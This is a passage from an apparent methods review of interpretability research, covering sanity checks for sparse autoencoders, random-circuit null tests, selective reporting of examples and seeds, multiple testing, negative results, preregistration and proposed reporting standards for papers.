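Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE instead. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the benchmarks measure how well an SAE has learned a network's features, ordinary SAEs should score much higher than these partly random ones.

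These are average scores over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 feature | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder came close on probing but did much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

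The fully trained SAE was better by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across two models, three layers and two types of SAE. The other comparisons do not show that the SAEs are equally good, because three seeds are too few to detect a small difference.

Sparse probing and automatic interpretation, as Chanin describes them, depend only on when features are active and how strongly. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn this through its encoder, which makes its good probing score less surprising. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant control for these two metrics, and it clearly lowered interpretation scores. Only about 30% of the features in the frozen-encoder SAE scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

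The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction of length one with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to some other, learned direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That is above the 0.4 at which Leask and colleagues found that features in two Gemma SAEs began to duplicate each other. Korznikov and colleagues tried stricter limits as well:

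| Similarity to the random start | Largest learned part | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.80 | 0.60 | 78.5% | 0.728 |
| At least 0.90 | 0.44 | 73.4% | 0.712 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.31 | 69.1% | 0.681 |
| Exactly 1 (frozen) | 0 | 43.0% | 0.562 |

All four rows start from directions drawn uniformly at random. For the frozen decoder in the earlier table, Korznikov and colleagues instead drew the directions to match the variation in real activations, which raised the variance explained from 43.0% to 57.0%. They conclude that directions close to random are enough for a good score. But most of the improvement over the frozen decoder appears as soon as the directions can move a little, so the small learned part may account for much of the score.

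Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data avoids this problem because they knew the true features. They generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some much more frequent than others, and trained four types of SAE. All four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them frequent ones. This is good evidence that an SAE can have a high reconstruction score and still miss most of the true features. They call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

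### Circuits compared with random circuits

A random network is a poor control for a circuit's faithfulness. It cannot do the task, so its score is about the same before and after ablation. The faithfulness formula divides by the difference between those scores, which is near zero. Researchers instead compare the circuit with random circuits from the same trained network.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned this comparison into a formal test. It examines whether a circuit preserves the network's performance, includes everything critical to the task, and is as small as possible. Because the ideal versions of these criteria are very strict, the paper also offers two flexible tests in which the researcher chooses the null hypothesis, for example that the circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits.

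If the circuit beat at most 90% of random circuits, its chance of beating 29 out of 29 random draws would be at most $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%, so 29 straight wins are enough to reject that hypothesis at the 5% level. Twenty straight wins would be too few, because $0.9^{20}$ is 12%. Twenty are enough in the Monte Carlo test, but its null hypothesis is only that the circuit is itself a random draw.

Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six published circuits. The hand-built circuits met the ideal criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

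The random circuits need to be similar in size and type to the circuit being tested, since a larger circuit usually preserves more of the behaviour. Even then, this test is easy to pass, because random sets of heads seldom contain all the parts of a working mechanism. A circuit can outperform nearly all of them and still be incomplete.

### Choosing a null

Each kind of null removes something different, so it can only answer a particular question.

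| Null | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Do the layers add anything to what the embeddings contain? |
| One reinitialised block | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the probe score this well if the labels had no connection to the activations? |
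| Partly trained network | Had the network already acquired this by an earlier stage of training? |
| Random components of equal size | Would any other part of the network of this size do as well? |

The wrong null can make a weak result look strong. In the invented example, a probe trained on shuffled labels would score about 50%, the same as guessing, so the researcher would still see a gain of 28 points and would not learn that a random network provides 20 of them. Rotating the activations would be even less informative, because a rotation preserves all distances and angles, and an ordinary linear probe can rotate its weights to match. Rotation is a useful control for a claim that single neurons stand for concepts.

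Papers also need to describe how they set the random weights. Heap and colleagues found that networks whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones resembled the trained network more closely than the network at initialisation did. They suspect that the size of the weights changes a lot during training. If a paper reports only a "randomly initialised baseline", readers can't tell which kind of random network it used.

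Compute limits how many null runs are practical. Some nulls for a probe need only one more pass through the network, but every null for an SAE requires another training run. Each SAE in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one GPU, so 20 would take about 240 hours. Heap and colleagues measured the variation between seeds only for their smallest model, with five seeds. Five null runs cannot give a p-value below 1/6 in the Monte Carlo test, but publishing all five scores would still show how far the trained network's score is from them.

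## Selected examples, tasks and results

A result can be stronger than those from every random network and still mislead readers if researchers picked it from a larger set that they don't show. Researchers can introduce this selection effect, without being dishonest, when they choose which examples to show for a feature, which tasks and prompts to study, which of several settings or seeds to report, or which studies to publish.

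### Examples shown for a feature

Researchers usually label a neuron or a feature after reading the texts on which it is most active. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the label can depend on the collection of texts. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and read the ten that most strongly activated each of several randomly chosen neurons. For neuron 221, three of the datasets suggested three different meanings:

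| Dataset | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | The meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | An event on a stated date |
| Novels | A character taking out an object, such as a business card |

A researcher who had only the Quora questions would probably have reported a neuron for song meanings.

Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 top tens for neurons (80%), but in only 4 of 29 random sets (14%). The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. That average probably comes from few neurons, because the 25 top tens are spread over four datasets. The annotators found patterns for random directions in BERT's activations about as often as for single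 neurons (27 of 33, or 82%), so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region. On a map arranged this way, sports reports would fill one area and recipes another. The easternmost sports reports would be neighbours, so they might all be about tennis, while the easternmost recipes might all be about bread. Someone who saw only the sports reports would conclude that "east" means tennis.

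Some directions had a more general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. They recommend testing interpretations on several datasets.

The ten texts that activate a feature most strongly are unusual within their own dataset. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) therefore sampled texts from the whole range of a feature's activation. One way to do this is to divide the range into intervals and draw the same number of texts at random from each. Suppose a feature has the label "coffee", and coffee appears in ten of ten texts from the highest interval, six of ten from the middle and one of ten from the lowest. The label then fits only the strongest activations, which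 are usually the rarest.

Sampling across activation intervals does not prevent the BERT illusion, because every interval still comes from the same dataset, so researchers need a range of texts as well as a range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the illusion persisted in the Quora data even after they removed the most unusual 10% of sentences.

The choice of features matters, as does the choice of texts. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned that an average interpretability score can mislead when it gives every feature equal weight. Suppose 99 features have accurate labels and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, while one feature has a bad label and is active on 90%. The labels are right for 99% of the features but for only about 10% of the activations. Equal weighting would hide a feature like Ronge and colleagues' "climate change"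 feature, which is active on almost every token.

The way a tool crops its examples can affect a score. Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, stores automatic interpretation tests in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit a feature's label. Most of the texts that activate the feature are 17-token extracts with the strongest activation in the middle. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing.

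Neuronpedia does not keep the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. When Chen assumed random positions for the marks on inactive texts, the rule scored 0.880 and its lead was no longer statistically clear. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence for a label, although Chen found no sign that the language models used the shortcut in the few items that could have revealed it.

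Readers can suspect selective reporting when a paper shows only the strongest examples, takes them all from one dataset, or does not explain how the researchers chose them. If the model and the SAE are public, an outsider can run them on other texts, sample examples at several activation levels, and count how many fit the feature's label.

### Tasks and prompts

Researchers tend to study behaviour they expect to be able to explain. The indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, takes only three short steps, so success on it is little evidence of how often the same tools would work on an arbitrary prompt. To estimate that rate, readers need to know how many prompts the researchers tried.

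Anthropic published an estimate of how often its attribution graphs give useful insight. The method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. The researchers then trace the steps from the prompt to the answer through this "replacement model" and draw them as a graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and describe their published examples as success cases and a biased sample.

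At that rate, ten successful case studies would take about forty prompts. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is rough. It depends on what they found satisfying and on the prompts they chose, which may have been easier than average. Still, given this rate, readers should take the case studies as showing that a mechanism operates on particular prompts, not as a reason to expect a clear explanation for another prompt.

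Lindsey and colleagues report a separate success rate for their case study of rhyme, in which Claude prepares a rhyme before it writes the line. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the planned word. Readers who saw only the rabbit example could easily assume that Claude always plans its rhymes.

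Lindsey and colleagues reduced another kind of selection by naming and grouping the features before measuring the effects of changing them. Otherwise they could have adjusted a label to fit the measured effects.

A more complete disclosure from 2026 concerns models trained on biological data. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) gives the outcome of all 141 hypotheses tested:

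| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Clearly negative | About 70 |
| Inconclusive | About 30 |
| At least pointing in the expected direction | About 40 |
| – of these, also passing the main null control | About 27 |
| – of these, also passing the strictest null control | Fewer than 15 |

A paper that described only the 27 results in the fourth row would have looked like a series of successes, each with a control. This rate is a share of hypotheses, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's figure of one quarter, which is a share of prompts.

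It is hard to tell from a finished paper whether its tasks were selected because they gave good results. Two signs are case studies reported without the number of attempts and a general claim that rests on a few neat example sentences. With an open model, an outsider can write new prompts of the same kind, decide beforehand what would count as success, and report the share that work. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Outsiders cannot check that figure, because they can explore the graphs Anthropic released for Claude 3.5 Haiku but cannot make new ones.

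### The best of several settings or seeds

Searching through many analyses produces apparent discoveries even when there is nothing to find. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive if the effect does not exist. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

A similar problem affects scores. If ten runs differ only by chance, one still has the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

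| Number of tests or runs | Chance of at least one false positive | Average lead of the best run over the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 standard deviations |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.51 |

Suppose two methods both average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points across runs. A team that runs its own method ten times and reports the best run can expect about 73%. If it runs the rival method once, it can expect 70%, and the 3-point difference comes entirely from the extra runs.

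A more realistic estimate uses Chanin's benchmark measurements, which imply a standard deviation of about 0.009 for sparse probing with one feature when only the evaluation seed changes. The best of ten evaluations of the same SAE would then exceed the average by about 0.014.

Tests in interpretability are seldom independent. For example, neighbouring layers have similar activations. Overlap between tests lowers the chance of getting at least one false positive, but not the average number of false positives. Mahale counted 18,480 possible analyses of one circuit task. If a researcher ran a test at the 5% level for each analysis and no effect existed, about 924 tests would be significant on average, however much the tests overlapped.

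The simplest correction for multiple testing is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each p-value must fall below 0.0025 instead of 0.05, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. But this works only if the researcher counts every test, including those on layers and metrics left out of the paper.

Researchers can choose a setting on one set of prompts and report its score on another, so that the luck that made the setting look best on the first set does not inflate the reported score. The held-out prompts also need to differ from the first set in ways that could expose a failure. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map, for instance, failed only when the test sentences contained new names. If researchers repeatedly use the same held-out prompts to choose between versions, those prompts no longer provide an independent test.

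Claims about a method need results from all the seeds, even when the circuits are tested on held-out prompts. If ten seeds give ten circuits that really differ in quality, the best one may keep its high score on new prompts. The score is then accurate for that circuit but higher than the method usually achieves.

Authors can disclose such choices in a few words. Chen tested how well a feature's activation can be predicted by always picking the token at the same position in each extract. Chen reports the correlation both for the middle token, chosen in advance (0.732), and for the best position, chosen after looking at the results (0.760). *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) studies how a small language model learns to use "she" after a girl's name and later stops doing so. The abstract reports one training run, and the main figure identifies that run's seed and shows the other two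 runs as fainter lines.

An outsider can look for signs of selection, such as a single seed, a score without a spread, or an unusual layer or threshold that the authors do not explain. The released code sometimes lists the settings they tried. There was a clearer sign in the acronym study that Bai and colleagues examined, where the code used only the first 20 examples. If the code runs, the most direct check is to repeat the analysis with new seeds and compare the published score with the new ones.

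### Studies that stay unpublished

If 20 teams each run one test of an effect that does not exist, using a 5% significance threshold, on average one team will get a false positive. If only that team publishes, the literature contains a false result even though every team reported honestly. Readers cannot tell from the published paper that the other teams ran the same test and found nothing.

Google DeepMind's account of its work on SAEs is a useful example of disclosure. Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a chat model, a practical task where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit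 the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

After these disappointing results, Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data, so they retrained some from scratch and fine-tuned others, in several variants. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. Trying many variants usually makes a positive result less convincing, but it strengthens this negative result because the extra attempts all went into improving the method that lost.

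Two details limit the conclusion. The team used SAE features to find accidental formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, then removed them, so the linear probes benefited from data that the SAEs had helped to clean. The probing experiments also cover only one kind of task on one family of models. Smith and colleagues say that no single negative result should change opinions much, but their own result, together with similar ones from other teams, led them to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

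They published the work as a collection of informal notes because they did not think it suited a paper. Many negative results are probably never published even informally. But negative results can pass peer review. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with strong alternatives, and they presented their largely negative findings at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. In the preprint, they remark on "surprisingly few negative results" about SAEs on practical tasks.

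Their forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled the team, and that the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a better baseline. If they had stopped earlier, they would have written a positive paper. Readers of other positive papers cannot tell how hard the authors looked for better baselines.

Defenders of SAEs can dispute what these failures mean only because both teams published them. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that the negative results concern concepts researchers already know, while SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown ones. This fits the main DeepMind result, since harmful intent is a known concept, and the formatting differences are a small example of discovery. But Kantamneni and colleagues found this kind of dataset flaw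 equally well with simpler methods.

The share of negative results in interpretability seems to be unmeasured. A count from a different part of machine learning, the use of neural networks to solve equations for fluids, gives some idea of how uneven a literature can be. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined 232 abstracts that mention positive or negative results:

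| Results mentioned in the abstract | Articles |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 220 (94.8%) |
| Both positive and negative | 12 (5.2%) |
| Only negative | 0 |

These figures cannot distinguish unpublished studies from negative results that authors left out or presented as positive. Authors also put their best results in the abstract, so the full papers may be more balanced.

Psychology journals have tried to reduce the incentive to report results selectively. In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the study plan and accepts the paper before the researchers have any results, so publication does not depend on a positive result.

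*Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) defines a negative result as a new method doing no better than existing ones, which is what the term usually means in machine learning. Interpretability also needs reports of cases where a search found no circuit or changing a feature had no effect. Until more of these appear, outsiders can search forums and workshop papers for failed attempts, or ask researchers who use a method how often it works.

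### Preregistration and exploratory work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends psychologists' reforms after their own wave of false positives as a precedent. One of these reforms is preregistration, which Mahale used for the study of circuit analyses. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes researchers who find an interesting pattern, build a hypothesis around it and then report both as though the hypothesis had come first. Readers can detect this by comparing the paper with a dated plan.

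The main objection to preregistration is that much of interpretability consists of finding out what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues, who did not preregister their hypotheses, expected Claude to improvise its rhymes, choosing a rhyming word only at the end of the line. Tracing the graph showed that it planned them in advance. A preregistered test of improvisation might have failed without revealing this planning. The researchers argue that forming the hypothesis is often the hardest step, and that tools for open-ended exploration will matter more as models become more complex.

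This is a good reason not to require a plan for every study, but it does not justify presenting a discovery as a test. Once Lindsey and colleagues had the planning hypothesis, someone with access to the model could draw fifty new poems at random and, before running the test, specify what would count as a planned word, the intervention, and the expected effect. The same paper could report both studies, with the original labeled exploratory and the new one confirmatory.

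Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, shows how such labels can work. The paper covers three studies of small networks trained on simulated fluid flow and marks each result as one of the following:

- **confirmatory**, if Modgil had fixed the rule in advance and applied it once to unseen data
- **exploratory**, if it came from earlier stages in which each step depended on the last
- **post hoc**, if Modgil chose the analysis or its reading after seeing the results

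In the last two studies, the program that loads the data would not open the test set unless the registered plan was in place and unchanged. One prediction was that at least four of five newly trained networks would contain a direction that controls the typical size of the eddies in the flow, but only three did. Without the stated minimum, "a majority of seeds" could have been reported as a success, but the paper reports that the networks missed the target. The estimate is still imprecise, because with only five networks a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 95%.

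Li and Sreedhar also published a full list of their predictions and counted the failures, including one that missed its threshold by 0.008. They had set rules for when a prediction could not be scored, for instance if editing the training data had damaged unrelated abilities. That rule excluded one prediction that would otherwise have counted as correct. Such rules are useful only if researchers set them in advance, since otherwise researchers could easily use them to discard failures.

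*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) measured a geometric property of SAE features in Gemma and found the opposite of its prediction. The paper argues that this result is trustworthy because the researchers froze the analysis beforehand. Registering the plan does make it unlikely that they steered the analysis towards the answer, but the plan can still rely on a poor measure. The study would still need null controls and a replication.

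Researchers can also make their selections before they preregister. If someone tries thirty prompts, keeps the one that works and then writes a plan around it, the test is confirmatory only for that prompt. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore provides a template for reporting how many versions of the prompt the researchers explored, which models they tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. The same items would suit a circuit study, along with items on corrupted prompts, metrics and thresholds.

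Modgil's three studies took only about 70 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card. In 2020 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS tried reviewing plans before results, but researchers can register a plan without a conference or journal. Modgil used version control, which records successive changes to files, as did Li and Sreedhar. Authors can set the dates in such a record themselves, so a copy with an independent registry is stronger evidence that the plan came first.

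## Proposed reporting standards and how to check a study

A registered plan, a null control and a count of failed attempts help outsiders judge a study, but authors mostly decide for themselves whether to publish them. Conferences already require some disclosure, and three recent papers propose going further.

### What NeurIPS requires

At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, every paper must include a checklist of 16 questions. The organisers reject a paper without review if it lacks the checklist. Authors answer each question "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS (2026) publishes the answers with the paper and asks reviewers to treat them as one factor in their evaluation. ACL Rolling Review, a review service for conferences on language processing, based its own checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version.

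One question on the NeurIPS paper checklist is whether the paper discloses all the information needed to reproduce its main results. NeurIPS does not require code for this, only "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as detailed instructions or access to a hosted model. If the model is closed, other researchers should still have some way to reproduce or verify the results. Authors may answer "No" to a separate question about code and data, and reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution.

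Two of the checklist's guidelines relate to common problems in interpretability. Authors should state their strong assumptions and how much the results depend on them. They should also say whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs. This disclosure is the checklist's closest equivalent to a count of discarded attempts. The checklist has no question about null controls or how authors chose the examples in a figure.

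### What a "Yes" tells a reader

Trott's 2025 study of previous-token heads includes a completed NeurIPS checklist. Five of the answers concern reproducibility:

| What NeurIPS asks for | Trott's answer | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information to reproduce the main results | Yes, in the Methods and Results sections and the repository | Where to look |
| Open code and data, with the exact command and software environment | Yes, with a link | That a repository exists |
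| Training and test settings, and how the author chose them | NA, because the study trained no models | Nothing about the test settings |
| Error bars or significance tests | Yes, standard errors and significance | The kind of error bar |
| Hardware, memory and running time | Yes, in a sentence in the Methods section | That the models ran on a 2022 Mac laptop |

The "NA" is wrong under the guidelines, which allow that answer only for papers without experiments. The paper does describe its test settings, so the error does little harm. The last "Yes" is generous, since the sentence it refers to gives neither memory nor running time.

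A "Yes" on the checklist can also be correct when the reporting has a small gap. Trott reports using 16 training checkpoints, but the list in the text includes step 1,000 twice, probably in place of another step. Someone repeating the study would need the code to find out which. The experiment's main limitation is that it measured only where heads attend, not what they do. The checklist directs readers to a section on objections for the paper's limitations, but this one appears in an earlier discussion.

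The answers therefore work best as an index to the paper. An "N/A" is harder to interpret, because it can mean that a question does not apply or that the information is not available. Readers need the justification to tell which.

### Whether the answers are accurate

There seems to be no estimate of how often interpretability researchers answer reproducibility checklist questions incorrectly. Evidence from machine learning in general suggests that the answers are a weak guide. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports on the first full use of the NeurIPS checklist. For 36% of submissions, authors said that error bars did not apply to their results, and only 34% of respondents found the answers useful for evaluating a submission. Papers with more "Yes" answers tended to be accepted more often. This may be because they were better papers, but it also gives authors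 a reason to answer "Yes".

According to *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), an early checklist for language research only required authors to indicate whether their paper contained each piece of information. The conferences did not release the answers with the papers, so readers could not compare the two.

In 2024, NeurIPS tried an LLM assistant to help authors with its paper checklist. In one example from *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), the authors had answered "Yes" to the question on code and mentioned a repository and a website. The assistant advised them to name the relevant section and include detailed instructions. Such advice can improve the justification for an answer, but *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that the assistant checks only what a submission claims. It argues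 that the checklist itself "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who had invented results could complete it just as easily.

A more demanding approach checks authors' answers by running their code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a checklist in which authors list every figure and table of results in the main text and state how much of each the submitted code can reproduce. An AI agent then follows the instructions and compares the output with the submitted paper. In the published example, a script runs without errors but gives different numbers from the paper. The example is synthetic, to protect the authors' anonymity, so it does not show how common such mismatches are.

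### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu, whose audit looked for identification assumptions in interpretability papers, want conferences to add five rules to their checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. For a causal claim, name the identification strategy, meaning the method that is supposed to single out the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
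4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

The fourth rule is stricter than the version in their paper's opening summary, where they ask authors to test or stress at least one core assumption. A conference would have to choose between the two versions. The weaker one would let authors test only the assumption they are surest of.

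Lin and Liu sketch how the rules would apply to the IOI study and name three assumptions. Wang and colleagues had already published most of the evidence that such a section would need:

| Assumption | Evidence in the IOI study | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit includes every route to the answer | In the worst completeness test, the circuit and the full network differed by 87% of the original logit difference | The heads take part in the task but are not the whole mechanism |
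| The intervention opens no parallel route | Backup heads compensated when the researchers ablated the main copying heads | Ablation understates what the main heads normally contribute |
| The logit difference captures the behaviour | It compares only the two names, and the correct name had an average probability of 49% | The claim covers the choice between the names, not the decision to output a name |

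The rules would have required little new work for this paper. Their main benefit would have been to put the evidence next to the claim it limits. But a reader who doubts a disclosed assumption still has to test it.

### Defining the explanation and its rivals

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks authors to begin by defining what would count as a good explanation. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that predicts the answers to questions about the network, such as what the output would be without a certain head. Authors choose the behaviour and inputs to explain, the questions, the class of explanations they will consider, and a measure of error. In slightly simplified notation, the error of an explanation $e$ is

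$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(M),\, S_e(q))\big].$$

Here $q$ is a question, $\mu$ determines how often each question comes up, $q(M)$ is the network's answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. Interchange intervention accuracy is one minus this error when the questions are interchange interventions and $D$ counts wrong predictions.

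The network with two interchangeable heads, A and B, shows why the choice of questions matters. The table compares its behaviour with the predictions of three explanations.

| Heads left in place | Network | "A does it" | "B does it" | "Either can do it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| A only | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| B only | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
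| Neither | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Error over all four questions | – | 25% | 25% | 0% |

A researcher who tests only the intact network and the network with both heads removed would find no error in any of the three explanations. Under the workflow, authors would then report all three. Removing tests cannot rule out any of them, because an explanation that passes every test also passes any smaller set of those tests.

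The remaining steps are to report how much error the best explanation leaves, how the result varies with seeds, data and settings, how it compares with null controls, and what kind of claim it supports. Repeated runs and null controls cannot decide between explanations that fit equally well. Choosing between them requires new questions or a narrower class of explanations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the formula as optional and asks only that authors be able to state their choices. The extra computation can also be modest, since researchers can estimate variation between prompts by resampling activations they have already stored.

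Reporting every surviving explanation is much harder, because researchers have listed them all only for tiny networks. For a large model, a realistic substitute would be to repeat the search with different prompts and seeds and publish every circuit found. That would show some of the ambiguity, though probably not all of it.

### Reviewing after publication

Lan and colleagues argue that review should continue after a paper appears. They propose a public platform for replications, negative results, criticism and partial experiments, much of which is now scattered across forums, social media and private messages. Contributors would have a career reason to do this work because they would build a record of their reviews, much as programmers do with public code.

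Researchers would also use the platform to write guidelines. Someone might propose that every circuit study use a particular test, and others would argue for or against it with links to experiments. The guidelines would remain open to revision. Lan and colleagues cite as a precedent a 2001 biology standard that lists the minimum information needed to interpret and reproduce microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

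Under the third part of the proposal, each claim on the platform would link to the specific plot, experiment or assumption behind it, rather than to a whole paper, as citations usually do. For example, a later paper that relies on the IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness would link to that measurement and its ablation settings. Anyone following the later claim would have received a warning when Miller and colleagues showed how much the score depends on those settings.

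Lan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help trace these links and estimate how well the evidence supports each claim, with people checking the results. This checking would be essential because two automated judges that assessed the same AI-written papers differed on how many passed an integrity check. The contributors would also need to agree on basic terms. Lan and colleagues call an exact repeat a "replication" and a repeat under varied conditions a "reproduction". Many researchers use the two words in nearly the opposite way.

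### Adoption so far

None of the three papers reports that a conference or laboratory has adopted its proposal. Lan and colleagues write that they have not yet gathered users for the platform. The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has no question specifically about identification assumptions, though the proposals may have come too late to influence it.

In 2026, NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for replication studies, one of its official tracks. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) welcomes successful replications, partial replications and failed ones. Authors must first have their study accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Even on this track, the organisers strongly recommend sharing code but do not require it.

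The track gives researchers a recognised place to publish replications, which is part of what Lan and colleagues want. But it covers only claims published in leading conferences and journals since 2025. A replication of the IOI study would not qualify, because that study appeared at a conference in 2023. Replications of Anthropic's studies of Claude also seem ineligible if the company has published those studies only in its own online series.

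### Objections to standards

One worry is that the field is too young for standards and its methods change too quickly. Lan and colleagues reply that researchers should start drafting guidelines now but test them in practice before trusting them. They also expect general techniques such as activation patching to last. Lin and Liu answer that their rules only require authors to state the assumptions their interventions already depend on.

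The recent history of SAEs gives some support to both sides. Google DeepMind has already made basic SAE research a lower priority, so a detailed standard for SAE papers might have become outdated quickly. A rule that authors report their seeds and settings would have been useful throughout and would also apply to later methods.

Authors may also learn to satisfy a rule with boilerplate that is useless to readers. Lin and Liu accept this risk and suggest guidance to help reviewers recognise perfunctory answers. This reply is weak because reviewers often lack the time even to run the code. In their own audit, Lin and Liu also counted sections devoted to assumptions, a test an author could pass by adding a heading. Boilerplate is harder to write when a rule requires something readers can check, such as the command that produces a figure or the number of random networks in a null control.

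Strict rules could discourage exploration, and all three proposals try to avoid this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, Lin and Liu apply their rules only to papers that use causal language, and Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that the community can remove if they prove arbitrary. Authors could exploit these exemptions by calling a study exploratory or descriptive. The label would still help readers, as long as the abstract did not then say that certain heads "implement" a behaviour.

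Others think practical success is enough, so if steering works, it may not matter whether the explanation behind it is correct. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define "works" and test it in conditions like those of actual use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a practical benchmark can mislead if it has no null control or estimate of uncertainty.

This objection is partly right. A team that claims only to detect harmful requests does not need to show how the model represents them. It still needs to compare its method with a strong baseline, as Google DeepMind found when an ordinary linear probe outperformed its SAE probes on new jailbreaks.

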